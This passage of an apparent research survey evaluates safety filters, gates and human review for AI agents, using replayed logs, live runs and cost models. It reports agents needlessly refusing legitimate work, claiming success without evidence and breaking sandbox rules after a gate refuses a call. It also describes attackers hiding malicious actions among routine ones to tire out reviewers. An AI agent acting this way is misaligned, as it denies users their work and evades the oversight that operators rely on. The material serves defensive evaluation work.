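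When a filter can return more than two verdicts, the evaluator must decide which ones count as blocks. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard that assigns each proposed tool call a level from 0 (pass) to 4 (block), with level 2 meaning "verify". Its main evaluation lets every call below level 4 run. It then rescores the same saved predictions, counting level 2 and above as a block.

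The table compares three versions of the guard. Two trained for ten rounds, one against a fixed collection of attack strategies and the other against a growing collection. Attack success is the share of attack episodes in which a forbidden call ran before any block. Wrongful blocks are the share of harmless episodes with at least one blocked call. The last two columns cover scenarios from groups not in the training data.

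| Guard | What counts as a block | Attack success | Wrongful blocks | Attack success, new groups | Wrongful blocks, new groups |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | Level 4 | 19.63% | 3.55% | 17.11% | 1.97% |
| Untrained | Level 2 and above | 3.18% | 14.58% | 4.61% | 18.42% |
| Fixed attacks | Level 4 | 10.84% | 6.73% | 9.21% | 5.92% |
| Fixed attacks | Level 2 and above | 2.80% | 12.52% | 1.97% | 17.11% |
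| Growing attacks | Level 4 | 8.22% | 7.48% | 7.89% | 5.92% |
| Growing attacks | Level 2 and above | 2.99% | 12.52% | 2.63% | 17.76% |

When only level 4 counts, the growing collection appears to help. Attacks succeeded in 44 of 535 episodes, against 58 with the fixed collection. Under the stricter rule the advantage disappears, with 16 successes against 15. Shang and colleagues examined the individual decisions and found that the guard blocked 15 attacks with the growing collection that it had not blocked with the fixed one. It had already marked 13 of those for verification with the fixed collection, so most of the gain came from changing "verify" to "block".

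Much of the benefit of training has the same explanation. Training cut successful attacks from 105 to 44 when only level 4 counted, but from 17 to 16 under the stricter rule. Under that rule, the trained guard's main advantage was that it wrongly blocked 67 harmless episodes instead of 78.

"Verify" holds a call for review, so its effect depends on what the reviewer decides, and Shang and colleagues didn't test any review. A reviewer who was always right would stop nearly all the attacks that the stricter rule stops and would release every harmless call marked "verify". We estimate that the untrained guard would then have an attack success of about 3.2% and wrongful blocks of 3.6%, and the guard trained on the growing collection would have about 3.0% and 7.5%. On these estimates the untrained guard looks like the better choice, although it would send 239 calls to the reviewer, compared with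 101 for the trained guard.

Without a reviewer, the choice of rule depends on how much worse a successful attack is than a wrongly blocked episode. With attacks making up 5% of episodes, as in the running example, the stricter rule would be worth using for the guard trained on the growing collection only if a successful attack were more than about 18 times as bad.

### When the filter supplies its own answer key

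Rosenthal's gate tests each proposal by copying the simulated plant and running the copy forward for 30 minutes. If the copy breaks any of nine safety limits, the gate blocks the proposal. Across 1,839 proposals, it blocked every unsafe one.

This perfect score follows from the definition of "unsafe". Rosenthal labelled a proposal unsafe if the gate's own simulation had recorded a broken limit, which is also the condition for blocking it. The calculation could have revealed a software fault, such as a block that the gate failed to carry out, but not a danger that the simulation missed. Rosenthal calls it "an audit of log consistency rather than an independent oracle". The confidence interval, from 100% to 100%, adds no information, because resampling cases with no errors always gives a set with no errors.

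The gate did miss real problems. In some runs, the model's proposals gradually moved away from the specified purity and followed the plant as it drifted. Each early proposal looked safe for the next 30 minutes, so the gate accepted it, but the proposals were dangerous as a sequence. None of those early proposals counts as a miss in the 100% figure.

A simple count of blocks would also have been misleading. Of the gate's 590 blocks, 318 replaced an off-target proposal with the specified target. Another 221 blocked the specified target and then substituted it again, so they changed nothing. The remaining 51 ended the run. In 534 of the 590 cases, the gate blocked the proposal because the specified purity was exactly at a safety limit, which left no room for even a tiny overshoot.

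Comparing runs with and without the gate gives better evidence for it, because the comparison doesn't rely on the gate's own assessments of proposals. At the operating point where the drift was worst, the median control error, which adds up the plant's deviation from its targets over time, fell from 6.40 without the gate to 0.49 with it.

Credit is also circular when someone reads a filter's log of blocks as a list of harms prevented. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate for customer-service agents that refuses an action if it can't find an adequate way to undo it. Every refusal comes with a reason that a person can inspect, but the reason concerns whether the action is reversible, not whether it is harmful. Buying a non-refundable ticket on purpose is irreversible but reasonable, and refusing that purchase would look the same in the log as a refusal that prevented serious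 harm.

Kang and colleagues measured the average reward for completing tasks, which rose in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. It rose from 0.351 to 0.462 with one small model on airline tasks and fell from 0.455 to 0.213 with a larger model on retail tasks. They warn that this reward doesn't directly measure prevented harm and can't separate the effects of their search for an undo path and of conservative blocking. They could separate these effects by comparing the gate with one that refuses the same number of actions at random.

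An independent label avoids this circularity, though it can also be wrong. The residual-risk figures in *LatentRiskBench* come from an automated auditor, so Cong and colleagues checked its verdicts against human annotators' and found close agreement (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). An operator who used the same auditor as a filter would need a different judge to evaluate it.

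### Which cases are in the test

Even with independent labels, a filter's score depends on which requests the designers included and how they are worded. People who want something harmful have good reason not to name it. In a study of streaming video, a prompt filter stopped 97.9% of the benchmark's requests but only 21.8% of the requests that never named the harm.

The way a benchmark selects its cases can also lower a filter's score. Cong and colleagues accepted a state-dependent case only if no single action revealed the violation. A checker that saw only the final action was therefore almost bound to fail. It detected 9% of the violations, while an auditor that reconstructed the earlier steps detected 96%. This shows that such violations exist and that a filter needs the earlier steps to find them, but not how common they are in ordinary work.

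Other choices remove difficult cases. Shang and colleagues kept a test case only if an automatic rule checker could reach a definite judgment and a person approved the label. The automatic checks removed 27% of candidates from familiar scenario groups and 38% from new ones. These requirements make the labels more reliable but leave out ambiguous cases, which a filter would probably find harder too.

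A single task can dominate a count of blocks. Eight of the 10 blocks in Zhao and Lin's benchmark occurred on the same suspicious task. All the blocks on Anthropic's models had the category "cyber", but most of the benchmark concerns payments, approvals and private records. The low count suggests that the filters target other kinds of harm, so it is weak evidence of how well they detect the harm they target.

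### One score or separate columns

The case for counting blocks as successes is strongest when someone is choosing a product. A customer who buys access to a model usually gets the provider's filter with it and cares about how the two behave together. Dropping the blocked runs would discard cases in which the safeguards worked, and scoring them as failures would penalise a provider for stopping harm. Counting them as successes also doesn't require running the model without its filter, which an outside evaluator may be unable to do.

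The argument doesn't show how much the filter contributed. The on/off experiments showed that some blocks only replace a refusal the model would have made itself. A provider can also change the filter without changing the model, and a combined score from before the change can't be used to estimate how much safety was lost. If the score also treats endless clicking and unanswered questions as safe, a system can score better by becoming less useful.

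Reporting each outcome in a separate column avoids this. For both the suspicious tasks and their twins, an evaluator can count the runs in which the system did harm, finished safely, declined, hit a filter, waited for a reply, ran out of steps, or failed for an unrelated reason. Readers who agree with Zhao and Lin can then add the blocks to the successes themselves, but no one can recover the separate counts from the total alone.

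The main objection to separate columns is that they give suppliers more figures to choose from. An evaluator can reduce that problem by naming the main score before the runs begin and publishing the counts beside it. Shang and colleagues did something similar when they reported results under both blocking rules instead of picking one after seeing the results. Readers could then see that the benefit of the growing attack collection depended on what counted as a block.

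## What replayed logs and live runs show about agents that are stopped

Benchmark designers can choose a convention for scoring a run that a filter ended. It is harder for an operator to estimate how much harm a filter would prevent in an agent's real work. The agent may have done damage before the filter blocked it, or may do it afterwards by another route, and either affects how much credit the filter deserves.

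Many filters, including Claude Code's, let the agent try again after a block. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a design in which the agent gets feedback when a tool call is blocked and can revise its plan and retry, up to a set limit. After that, the block becomes permanent and a person gets an alert. The filter in *OSGuard* (2026), for agents that operate a computer, considers at most three proposals at any one point in a task. The offline version of the OSGuard benchmark scores only the verdict on a single action, so the score doesn't depend on what the agent would have tried next.

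Operators usually start from existing logs, because testing a new filter live exposes users to the risk it is meant to block. *agent-risk* works out how much of a filter's effect operators can determine from these logs, then checks the answers against live runs.

### Replaying one episode

In its set-up, a second model, called the monitor, gives each proposed tool call a risk score, and a gate acts on the score. The logs come from runs under the release-all policy, in which the gate runs every call. To predict what a stricter gate would do, the researchers apply its rule to the recorded scores up to the first step where the stricter gate would have acted differently.

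Their toy episode has four steps, with made-up scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate that acts on any score above 0.94 would step in at the third. Up to that point, the log shows exactly what would have happened under the new gate. Three things remain open:

- If the gate ends the episode, what does the stop cost? As noted earlier, the operator has to declare this value.
- Did the stop prevent the harm? Harm at the second step would have come before it, and harm at the fourth would not have happened. A log that records only whether the episode was harmful can't distinguish the two.
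- If the gate refuses the call and lets the agent continue, what does the agent do next? It would be responding to a message that appears nowhere in the log.

A whole log therefore divides into three groups of episodes, and the probability of harm under the new gate is the sum of three parts:

P(harm) = P(harm, unchanged) + P(harm, stopped) + P(harm, continuing).

If the new gate would never have acted in an episode, the operator can read the result from the log. If the gate would have stopped the episode, the operator can work out the result from the log and the declared stop value. If the gate would have acted but let the agent continue, the operator needs similar cases in the log, new runs, or bounds that cover everything the agent might do.

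Replaying a log works only if nothing else about the system changes and the agent doesn't behave differently because it expects the gate. Under those conditions, a run that the gate stops is straightforward to replay. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) replays 336 recorded runs on the same reasoning, under two rules for ending a session. Each rule depends only on what has happened so far, so cutting a recording at the first stop gives the same outcome as running the rule, without new model calls. The study measured whether agents finished their tasks, not whether they did harm.

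### Harm before the stop, and after it

*agent-risk* defines harm as the agent breaking one of four rules while working in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The rules forbade using the network, changing files outside the agent's working folders, running destructive commands outside those folders, and gaining extra privileges. An automatic checker looked for violations after each call. The main agent was an open model with 14 billion parameters that used bash, a standard command line.

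The researchers declared that a stop ends the episode as a failure, keeps any harm already done, and adds none later. G-CARB's harm ledger also keeps the harm done before a stop. On a log of 1,000 episodes, replay predicted harm in 3.9% of episodes under the stopping gate, and 1,000 live runs gave 3.0%. The match shows that the replay software works, but it doesn't test the declared rule for stops, because the live runs also ended at the stop and nobody watched for later consequences.

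The value matters a great deal here because the gate stopped so many episodes. In 372 of the 1,000, it stepped in before any harm had occurred. If each of those stops later led to harm with probability p, for example because somebody had to deal with a half-finished change, the rate would be

3.9% + 37.2% × p.

p would have to be under about 16% to meet an illustrative target of less than 10%. An operator who declares p = 0 is probably close to right for a coding exercise in a disposable sandbox, but that assumption is much harder to justify when the gate halts an agent halfway through moving a customer's records.

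The timing of harm is a simpler problem, because a log can record it. The researchers replayed the stopping gate on a separate log of 300 episodes. They could certify a harm rate of 6.4% with 95% confidence when the log recorded the step at which harm occurred. Without that record, they had to allow for the possibility that harm had come before the stop in every episode where it could have, which raised the certified rate to 15.9%.

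Collecting more episodes would not close that gap. The two ceilings are based on 12 and 37 harmful episodes, or 4.0% and 12.3% of the log, and a larger log would only lower each ceiling toward its own rate.

A log without times can also make a filter look better than it is. With a stronger agent, a 27-billion-parameter model, such a log was consistent with anywhere from 18.9% to 33.1% harm under the gate. The log with times gave about 23%, and live runs gave between 22.4% and 22.6%. A supplier who assumed that every stop had come in time would have reported 18.9%, crediting the gate with blocking harm that the agent had already done.

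An operator can sometimes work out afterwards when harm occurred. In a simulated airline, harm meant a booking change that broke the airline's written policy. The agent's tool calls completely determined the state of the database, so rerunning the checker on the logged calls recovered the timing in all 1,200 episodes.

### When the agent tries again

The largest test in the paper concerns gates that refuse a call and let the agent continue. The researchers recorded 7,200 episodes of the stronger agent with every call allowed, then predicted the effect of two retry gates, each allowing two retries. Gate 1 would have refused at least one call in 14% of the episodes, and Gate 2, which had a lower threshold, in 41%. The researchers also ran both gates live on the same 7,200 tasks.

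The table compares the live result with several ways of reading the log. "Averted" is the harm rate with no gate minus the rate in the preceding column.

| How the estimate treats a refusal | Gate 1: harm | Gate 1: averted | Gate 2: harm | Gate 2: averted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ignores it | 34.45% | 0 | 34.45% | 0 |
| Treats it as the end of the episode | 24.45% | 10.0 points | 10.02% | 24.4 points |
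| Deletes the refused call and keeps the rest of the log | 31.1% | 3.4 points | 19.0% | 15.4 points |
| Reruns the agent from the refusal onward | 27.9% | 6.5 points | 15.8% | 18.6 points |
| Live runs | 28.8% | 5.7 points | 16.5% | 17.9 points |

Counting each refusal as a final stop credits Gate 1 with averting 10.0 points of harm when it averted 5.7, so 43% of the credit is false. The same method credits Gate 2 with 24.4 points when it averted 17.9, so 27% of the credit is false. Gate 1, the looser gate, loses a larger share of its credit, perhaps because it is also more likely to let the second attempt through.

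According to the published counts, about 2,480 of the 7,200 episodes were harmful with no gate. Gate 2 would have refused a call in about 84% of those, but in some of them the agent had already broken a rule before the first refusal. If the refusal had ended the episode, the gate would have averted 71% of the harm. In the live runs, where the agent could try again, the gate averted 52%. The reruns suggest that in about 420 episodes the agent first broke a rule after the gate had refused a call.

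The gap between predicted and measured benefit is even larger for the airline agent, though on fewer cases. Harm occurred in 51.2% of episodes with no gate. The rate predicted by counting refusals as stops was 46.25%, about 5 points lower. With the live retry gate it was 49.8%, 1.4 points lower, a difference that may be due to chance in a test of 1,200 episodes.

The researchers declared in advance that they would approve a gate if, with 95% confidence, harm was at most 25% and task success was at least 37%. In the live runs, Gate 1 failed and Gate 2 passed. Counting refusals as stops and taking the resulting estimates at face value would have reversed both decisions. Gate 1's estimated harm was 24.45%, just under the ceiling. Gate 2's estimated task success was only 33.4%, because the calculation leaves out the work that the agent finishes after a refusal.

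The wrong approval depends on ignoring the margin of error. With the declared 95% bounds, the same calculation approves neither gate, because the 24.45% estimate isn't far enough below 25%. The researchers also made the face-value comparison after seeing the data. The mistake is still realistic, because operators often compare a single estimated rate with a limit. The error exaggerates both what the gate prevents and the amount of work lost because of it, so an operator can't assume that the two will cancel.

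Deleting the refused calls and keeping everything else leads to the right decision on both gates. But it credits Gate 1 with only 3.4 points, because the agent in the edited log continues as if no call had been refused. The decision was right partly by luck, since the same wrong estimate could have led to the wrong decision under a different ceiling.

### Rerunning only what the log leaves open

Without new runs, the log can only give a range for harm, which is 24.4% to 34.5% under Gate 1 and 10.0% to 45.1% under Gate 2. The lower bounds assume that the agent gives up after a refusal, and the upper bounds assume that it breaks a rule whenever it has another step after a refusal. Gate 2's upper bound is well above the 34.45% harm with no gate, so the log alone couldn't show that the gate would reduce harm.

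These ranges widen as episodes get longer. In a separate log of episodes up to 40 steps long, the weaker agent's harm under a stopping gate stayed at about 4.3% from the 15th step on. A retry gate would have left 77% of episodes unchanged after one step and 57% after 40. At 40 steps, harm under the retry gate could have been anywhere from 4.3% to 47.3%, based on the log.

To narrow the range, the researchers had saved a copy of the sandbox, a snapshot, before every step with a fairly high risk score. They restored the copy from just before the first refusal, gave the agent its earlier messages and the refusal, and let it continue. For Gate 2 the arithmetic is short. The 4,271 unchanged episodes included 387 harmful ones. In 92 others the first refusal came at the last step, when no retry was possible, and 23 of those were already harmful. Of the remaining 2,837, which the researchers reran,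 730 ended with harm on the record:

(387 + 23 + 730) / 7,200 = 15.8%.

The researchers fixed both predictions before looking at the live results. Live harm was higher than predicted by 0.8 points for Gate 1 and 0.7 for Gate 2, within their preset margin of 1.5 points. That is accurate enough for approving a gate but less impressive as a measure of credit, because 0.8 points is about 15% of the harm Gate 1 averted. In all four of the paper's comparisons between reruns and live retry gates, the reruns made the gate look better than it did live, though two of the differences were only 0.1 points.

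The decision on Gate 2 had a wide margin for error. About 26% of its reruns ended with recorded harm, and that share would have had to reach 49% for the gate's overall rate to hit the 25% ceiling.

Rerunning took 15% as many calls to the agent as testing both gates live on every task, and half as many as a smaller live test that would usually have reached the same decisions. These comparisons leave out the calls needed to record the original log. An operator who has to record it first would make fewer calls with the smaller live test.

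The restored state has to match the original. In an earlier attempt by the same researchers, none of ten restorations from later steps passed their checks, so they used bounds for those episodes instead. The later checks compared only files, and other parts of the environment could have differed. Starting from a clean sandbox instead can mislead. When a second agent took over work that another had begun, it broke the rules in 11.5% of episodes. When it was tested alone on the same tasks, it broke them in 17.8% of episodes from a clean start and in just under 12% from a snapshot of the first agent's work.

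A log from one model also doesn't show how a new model would behave. When the researchers gave both models the same inputs and random seeds, the original model reproduced all 99 logged episodes and a candidate replacement reproduced none. An operator who changes the model has to estimate the filter's benefit again and can't use the old log to do it.

Another test violated the assumption that the agent doesn't react to the gate in advance. The researchers ran 400 tasks with a stopping gate that the agent's prompt didn't mention, and the same 400 with a prompt that announced it. The gate stopped 153 episodes when unannounced and 181 when announced. Replay from ordinary logs predicted the first number closely but missed the second. Harm occurred in 10 episodes in each case, so the 28 extra stops didn't measurably reduce harm. An operator who counted only stops would have wrongly concluded that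 the announcement made the gate more protective. The test can't show whether the agent understood the warning or merely responded to a different prompt.

All of these results come from one family of open models, in two kinds of sandbox, with agents that were not trying to get around the gate. Other agents may respond to a refusal quite differently, so the error measured here from counting refusals as stops can't be used to correct results for other gates or agents.

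### Identical logs, different results

Even with a larger log or a more accurate detector, we still need to observe how an agent responds to a refusal. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves this with two imaginary agents. Each makes two proposals, and the detector gives every proposal the same score. The first proposal is harmful with probability q. If the gate allows it, the second proposal is harmless for both agents. Their unfiltered logs are therefore statistically identical, and the detector is equally accurate on both.

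The agents differ only in what they propose after the gate blocks their first proposal. Agent A's next proposal is harmless, while Agent B's is harmful with probability p.

Suppose q is 10% and p is 50%. With no gate, each agent does harm in 10% of episodes. A gate that blocks only the first proposal reduces Agent A's rate to zero and raises Agent B's to 50%. To prevent all harm, a gate must block the first proposal of either agent, since the detector's score gives it no way of telling which ones are harmful. It can then leave Agent A alone, but it has to block Agent B's second proposal too. The expected number of harmless proposals blocked per episode is

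Agent A: 1 − q = 0.9
Agent B: (1 − q) + (1 − p) = 1.4.

No method that uses only unfiltered logs and detector scores can determine which of the two figures applies. The proof assumes that both kinds of agent are possible, so its conclusion may not apply to an operator with good reason to rule out Agent B. The proof also doesn't establish how often real agents behave like Agent B, which has to be measured in live runs.

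Ray did live runs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted attacks also used to test G-CARB. A small open model did the tasks, and another model judged each tool call before it ran. The gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked relatively few calls, while the gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge blocked most of them. Each condition had 949 episodes. The last two columns come from a separate rerun that matched 389 episodes by task and attack.

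| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded only without the gate | Attacks that succeeded only with the gate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% | – | – |
| Lighter | 12% | 30 | 24.3% | 29 | 22 |
| Heavier | 78% | 4 | 18.0% | 34 | 5 |

The last two columns matter most for credit. The lighter gate appears to have prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when it was running, so its net benefit was 7, which could easily be chance. An evaluator who looked only at the 38 attacks that had succeeded without the gate would have credited it with all 29. The heavier gate prevented 34 attacks, and 5 others succeeded only when it was running, which is clearly better than chance.

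Some of the attacks that succeeded only with a gate may reflect ordinary variation between runs, though Ray takes them as proof that blocking changes what agents do later. With no gate, the same 389 combinations produced 45 successful attacks the first time and 38 the second. Repeating the runs without a gate and counting the attacks whose outcome changed would show how much of the 29 and the 22 is noise.

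Over all 949 episodes, the heavier gate averted 41 successful attacks, but the agent completed about 70 fewer tasks. On the office tasks, no attack succeeded with or without the gate. The gate still blocked 85% of calls there, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Every episode in this test contained an attack, which favours the gate. If only 5% did, and the gate interfered with the other episodes just as much, it would avert about 2 successful attacks for the same 70 lost tasks. A successful attack would then have to be about 34 times as bad as a lost task for the gate to be worth running. The test also did not compare the gate with one that blocks 78% of calls at random, so some of the protection may have come from preventing the agent from doing much.

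If an agent can see a gate's blocks, Ray recommends reporting paired runs, task success and cumulative cost alongside the detector's error rates. The paired runs serve the same purpose as the on/off tests of text filters, but the agent must run to the end in both conditions.

### Assigning credit run by run

Totals for two conditions show only the net effect, not the gains and losses within it. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) tried to recover those gains and losses by having people read the runs. Their system gives a coding agent written rules drawn from past failures, such as not weakening a test to make it pass. It can't intercept an action, so it isn't a filter in the sense used so far, but the study is useful here because of how it assigns credit.

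The experiment used 100 tasks, each with one step designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a file that doesn't exist. Claude Code, running the model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without. Every run began in a fresh copy of the same software project. With the rules, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. The share that handled the bad step correctly, did nothing abnormal and completed all the legitimate work rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

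Three reviewers then placed each of the 300 runs that used the rules in one of six categories. A safety gain meant the rules had prevented an abnormal action that occurred without them, and a safety loss meant they had introduced one. A benign loss meant the agent had failed to do legitimate work because of the rules.

| Effect of the rules | Runs |
|---|---:|
| Safety gain, no benign loss | 100 |
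| Safety gain with benign loss | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Benign loss only | 25 |
| Safety loss only | 6 |
| Safety loss with benign loss | 1 |

The rules produced 129 safety gains, 7 safety losses and 55 benign losses. Comparing only the totals would have shown 127 fewer abnormal runs, close to the net gain of 122 in the table, but not the 7 runs that the rules made worse.

The benign losses match the totals less well. The number of runs that completed all their legitimate work fell by only 21, from 147 to 126, and that drop wasn't statistically significant. If the rules really caused 55 losses, other runs must have completed work that the agent would otherwise have left undone. The six categories don't count such gains, so the table may overstate the rules' overall harm to legitimate work. But the reviewers found that the agent needlessly refused or abandoned legitimate work in 58 runs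 with the rules and in none without them, so the losses are not merely an artefact of the categories.

The reviewers worked independently at first and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81, but they could still have misidentified the cause. The rules appeared in the record of each run, so all three reviewers knew which condition they were reading and may all have expected the rules to help. The agent also attempted each task three times in each condition, so no guarded run has a single unguarded run to compare it with, and two attempts at the same task can differ by chance.

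Comparing whole tasks relies less on the reviewers' judgments about causes. Of the 100 tasks, 41 showed abnormal behaviour only without the rules, 3 only with them, 33 in both conditions and 23 in neither. The gap between 41 and 3 is hard to explain by chance, but the reviewers knew which condition each run was in, and this could have affected which runs they called abnormal.

"Abnormal" also covers much more than harm, including editing an unrelated file and claiming success without evidence. Not all 129 safety gains are therefore averted harms, and the study doesn't grade them by severity. It tested one model on one software project, with a provocation in every task, so the gains would probably be rarer in ordinary work. The study, *agent-risk* and Ray's paper are all preprints, and none tests its estimates on an agent doing real work for customers.

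## Models and simulations that put a price on averted loss and review

The replays and live runs counted harmful episodes. An operator deciding whether to buy a filter or how many reviewers to hire also has to compare the harm averted with the cost of averting it, in the same unit. This matters most for held outputs, because reviewers' time costs money and reviewers make mistakes.

### A reviewed hold in the running example

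So far, Filter A has blocked all 100 outputs it withholds. Suppose it sends them to reviewers instead, at a cost of 0.5 units per output. The reviewers release 4 of the 40 harmful outputs and 54 of the 60 harmless ones.

| | All 100 blocked | All 100 reviewed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Averted loss | 400 | 360 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 28% |
| Value of harmless outputs lost | 60 | 6 |
| Review cost | 0 | 50 |
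| Net averted loss | 340 | 304 |

An operator who recorded these holds as blocks would report the figures in the first column, but the actual results would be those in the second. The reviewers recover 54 units of harmless value, but their time costs 50 units and the harmful outputs they release cause another 40 units of loss. Even perfect reviewers would raise the net only to 350.

Review helps Filter B much more, raising its net from −72 to about 77 if its reviewers make mistakes at the same rates. Reviewers have far more value to recover because 92% of the outputs that Filter B withholds are harmless.

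### When review is worth its cost

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives a rule for when a person should check a value that software has read from a document. Suppose the value is correct with probability q, an error costs L, a review costs c, and the chance of an error after review is r. Accepting the value immediately has an expected loss of (1 − q)L, and reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is better when

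c + rL < (1 − q)L.

Dividing by L and rearranging gives

q < 1 − r − c/L.

For Filter A's held outputs, q is 60%, r is 4% (4 harmful releases in 100 reviews) and c/L is 0.5/10, or 5%. Since q is well below the 91% threshold, review is better than releasing these outputs unchecked.

However, the rule leaves out blocking, which is the cheapest option for Filter A's held outputs. Releasing one costs 4 units on average, reviewing it costs 0.96 and blocking it costs 0.60.

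We can extend the rule to cover all three options. Let p be the probability that an output is harmful, and suppose reviewers get 10% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones wrong, as in the example. The expected costs are

release: 10p

block: 1 − p

review: 0.5 + 0.1 × 10p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.9p.

Review is cheapest when p is between about 6.6% and 21%. The operator should release outputs below that range and block outputs above it. Filter B's average of 8% is inside the range, and Filter A's 40% is above it. At these prices, blocking the most dangerous-looking outputs is better than sending them to a reviewer, because the reviewer will sometimes let one through.

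The range depends on the prices. If a harmful release costs 100 units instead of 10, review is cheapest between about 0.7% and 3.7%. If a harmful release still costs 10 units but a review costs more than about 0.73, review is never the cheapest option.

Review raises Filter A's accuracy but lowers its net. Accuracy doesn't reflect this loss because it counts a harmful release and a wrongful block as equally bad. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove that review raises accuracy if and only if the reviewers are more accurate than the automatic system on the cases they receive. Filter A's reviewers easily meet this condition, since they are right on 90 of the 100 held outputs, while blocking all 100 would be right on only 40.

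Their cost rule therefore sets a separate cost for each kind of reviewer mistake. They tested several policies on predictions of when a stretch of the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon. Missing a warm day cost 100 units, a false alarm cost 3 and a review cost 1. They describe these prices as illustrative. One policy sent 93.2% of the model's errors to reviewers, but it required reviewing 74.8% of days and cost 1.244 units a day. Having a perfect reviewer check every day would have cost 1 unit a day. Chow's rule, applied to the model's own confidence, sent 31.0% of days to review and cost 0.416 units a day.

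### When reviewers can't check everything

False alarms can take up most of a review team's time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a false-positive rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. If there were also 100 harmful actions among them, reviewers would see about 100 false alarms for each real case.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, studied which answers to check first when reviewers can't check them all. They argue that the most suspicious answer isn't always the best one to check, since a reviewer may be unable to correct it. Their score multiplies the estimated chance that an answer is wrong by how easily a reviewer could fix it and by its severity, then divides by the cost of review.

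The test used 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by the new score left 60.0%, the lowest possible with 144 reviews. But about 102 of the wrong answers chosen by the new score were fixable under the benchmark's rules, compared with about 43 of those chosen by risk alone. After repair, 71.6% of the wrong answers were still exposed under the new score, compared with 88.1% under risk alone.

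The new ranking also left more severe errors unreviewed. When Park and colleagues weighted the unreviewed errors by severity, exposure rose from 0.549 to 0.668, because the easiest errors to fix tended to be the least serious. The ranking's advantage also depends on assumed ratings of how fixable each kind of error is. Raising the two ratings behind the fixability score by 0.2 removed it. No human reviewers took part, so we don't know whether people would find the same errors easy to fix.

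For a safety filter, ease of repair probably matters less. The benchmark gives no credit for withholding a bad answer, but a safety reviewer can simply refuse to release a harmful output. Yu, Liu and Zhang prove a more general rule, which is to review the cases with the largest expected saving. The saving depends on what happens to outputs that nobody reviews:

- If the system releases them, a review saves 9.1p − 0.6 units in the running example, so reviewers should start with the outputs most likely to be harmful.
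- If the system blocks them, a review saves 0.4 − 1.9p units, so reviewers should start with the outputs least likely to be harmful.

The same queue therefore needs the opposite order if the operator changes the default.

A review's value may also fall as the queue grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each additional review, to a minimum of 20%. The guard chose which of 125 agent actions to send to this reviewer and allowed the rest.

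| Reviews before fatigue | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions allowed at that share | Dangerous actions allowed if all are reviewed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan says this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't a finding about people. The percentages also aren't rates of harm, because 52 of the 83 actions counted as dangerous were ones that needed approval, and a reviewer who approved one of those wasn't necessarily wrong. The simulation leaves out the option of blocking actions that a tired reviewer can't check properly.

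Turan also simulated an attacker who hides a malicious action among routine ones. With 50 routine actions as cover, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review. With the same cover, it never succeeded against a guard that sent 26%, though larger numbers of routine actions eventually wore down the second guard's reviewer too.

The price of a review also depends on how busy the reviewers are. *Queue & AI* (2026) models how much each extra minute of checking delays other tasks, and includes that delay in the cost of a reviewer's time. An operator with a long queue should therefore price a reviewer's time above the reviewer's wage.

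### Charging for refunds wrongly refused

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) applies the earlier proposal for insuring agents' actions to several tasks. A gate puts a cautious price on each risky action and allows the action only if the remaining budget covers that price. Otherwise, the agent takes its safe default, such as drafting a refund for a person to approve.

Chen's simulation has five customer-service cases, including a routine refund, a refund flagged as possible fraud and a request to delete an account. It assigns costs to wrongful refunds, fraud and compliance failures. It also assigns a cost to denying a legitimate request, to represent the loss of customers who leave. Chen includes this last cost because without it, the gate would become a "block everything" filter.

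In the table, "authority released" is the share of the agent's requested power to act that the gate allows, weighted by the type and size of each action. The last column is the unrestricted loss of $302 minus that row's loss.

| Policy | Authority released | Average loss | Loss averted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gate, budget up to 100 | 20% | $13 | $289 |
| Gate, budget 200 | 40% | $42 | $260 |
| Gate, budget 400 | 63% | $52 | $250 |
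| Gate, budget 700 | 77% | $147 | $155 |
| Gate, budget 1,000 or more | 100% | $302 | $0 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 74.7% | $287 | $15 |
| Unrestricted | 100% | $302 | – |

The fixed cap and the gate with a budget of 700 release similar shares of authority, but the gate's loss is about half as large. Withholding more authority can't explain the difference, so this is the best evidence in the simulation that the gate is good at selecting what to release.

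The tightest setting has the lowest loss even when wrongful denials are charged. The published totals combine the two kinds of loss, but denials can account for at most $13 of the average loss at the tightest setting. The charge for a wrongful denial would have to be at least 3.2 times as large before any looser setting in the table could do better, and at least 23 times as large before having no gate could. A business that loses long-standing customers over refused refunds might well use a charge more than three times as large.

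The result also depends on the mix of cases. If the costly cases were ten times rarer, the unrestricted loss would fall to about $30 per case, and a denial charge of $13 could offset nearly half of the loss the gate averts. Chen's list of charges also omits the time staff spend handling the drafts, so the figures in the last column are net of wrongful denials but not of review.

A live test of the same gate on a database shows why the denial charge is needed. Three models each attempted two clean-up tasks five times. With a budget of 500, the gate averted $1,350 in every run of one task and $700 in every run of the other. The gate priced deleting a table at about 6,400, so that budget always ruled it out. A policy that blocked every risky action would have averted the same amounts.

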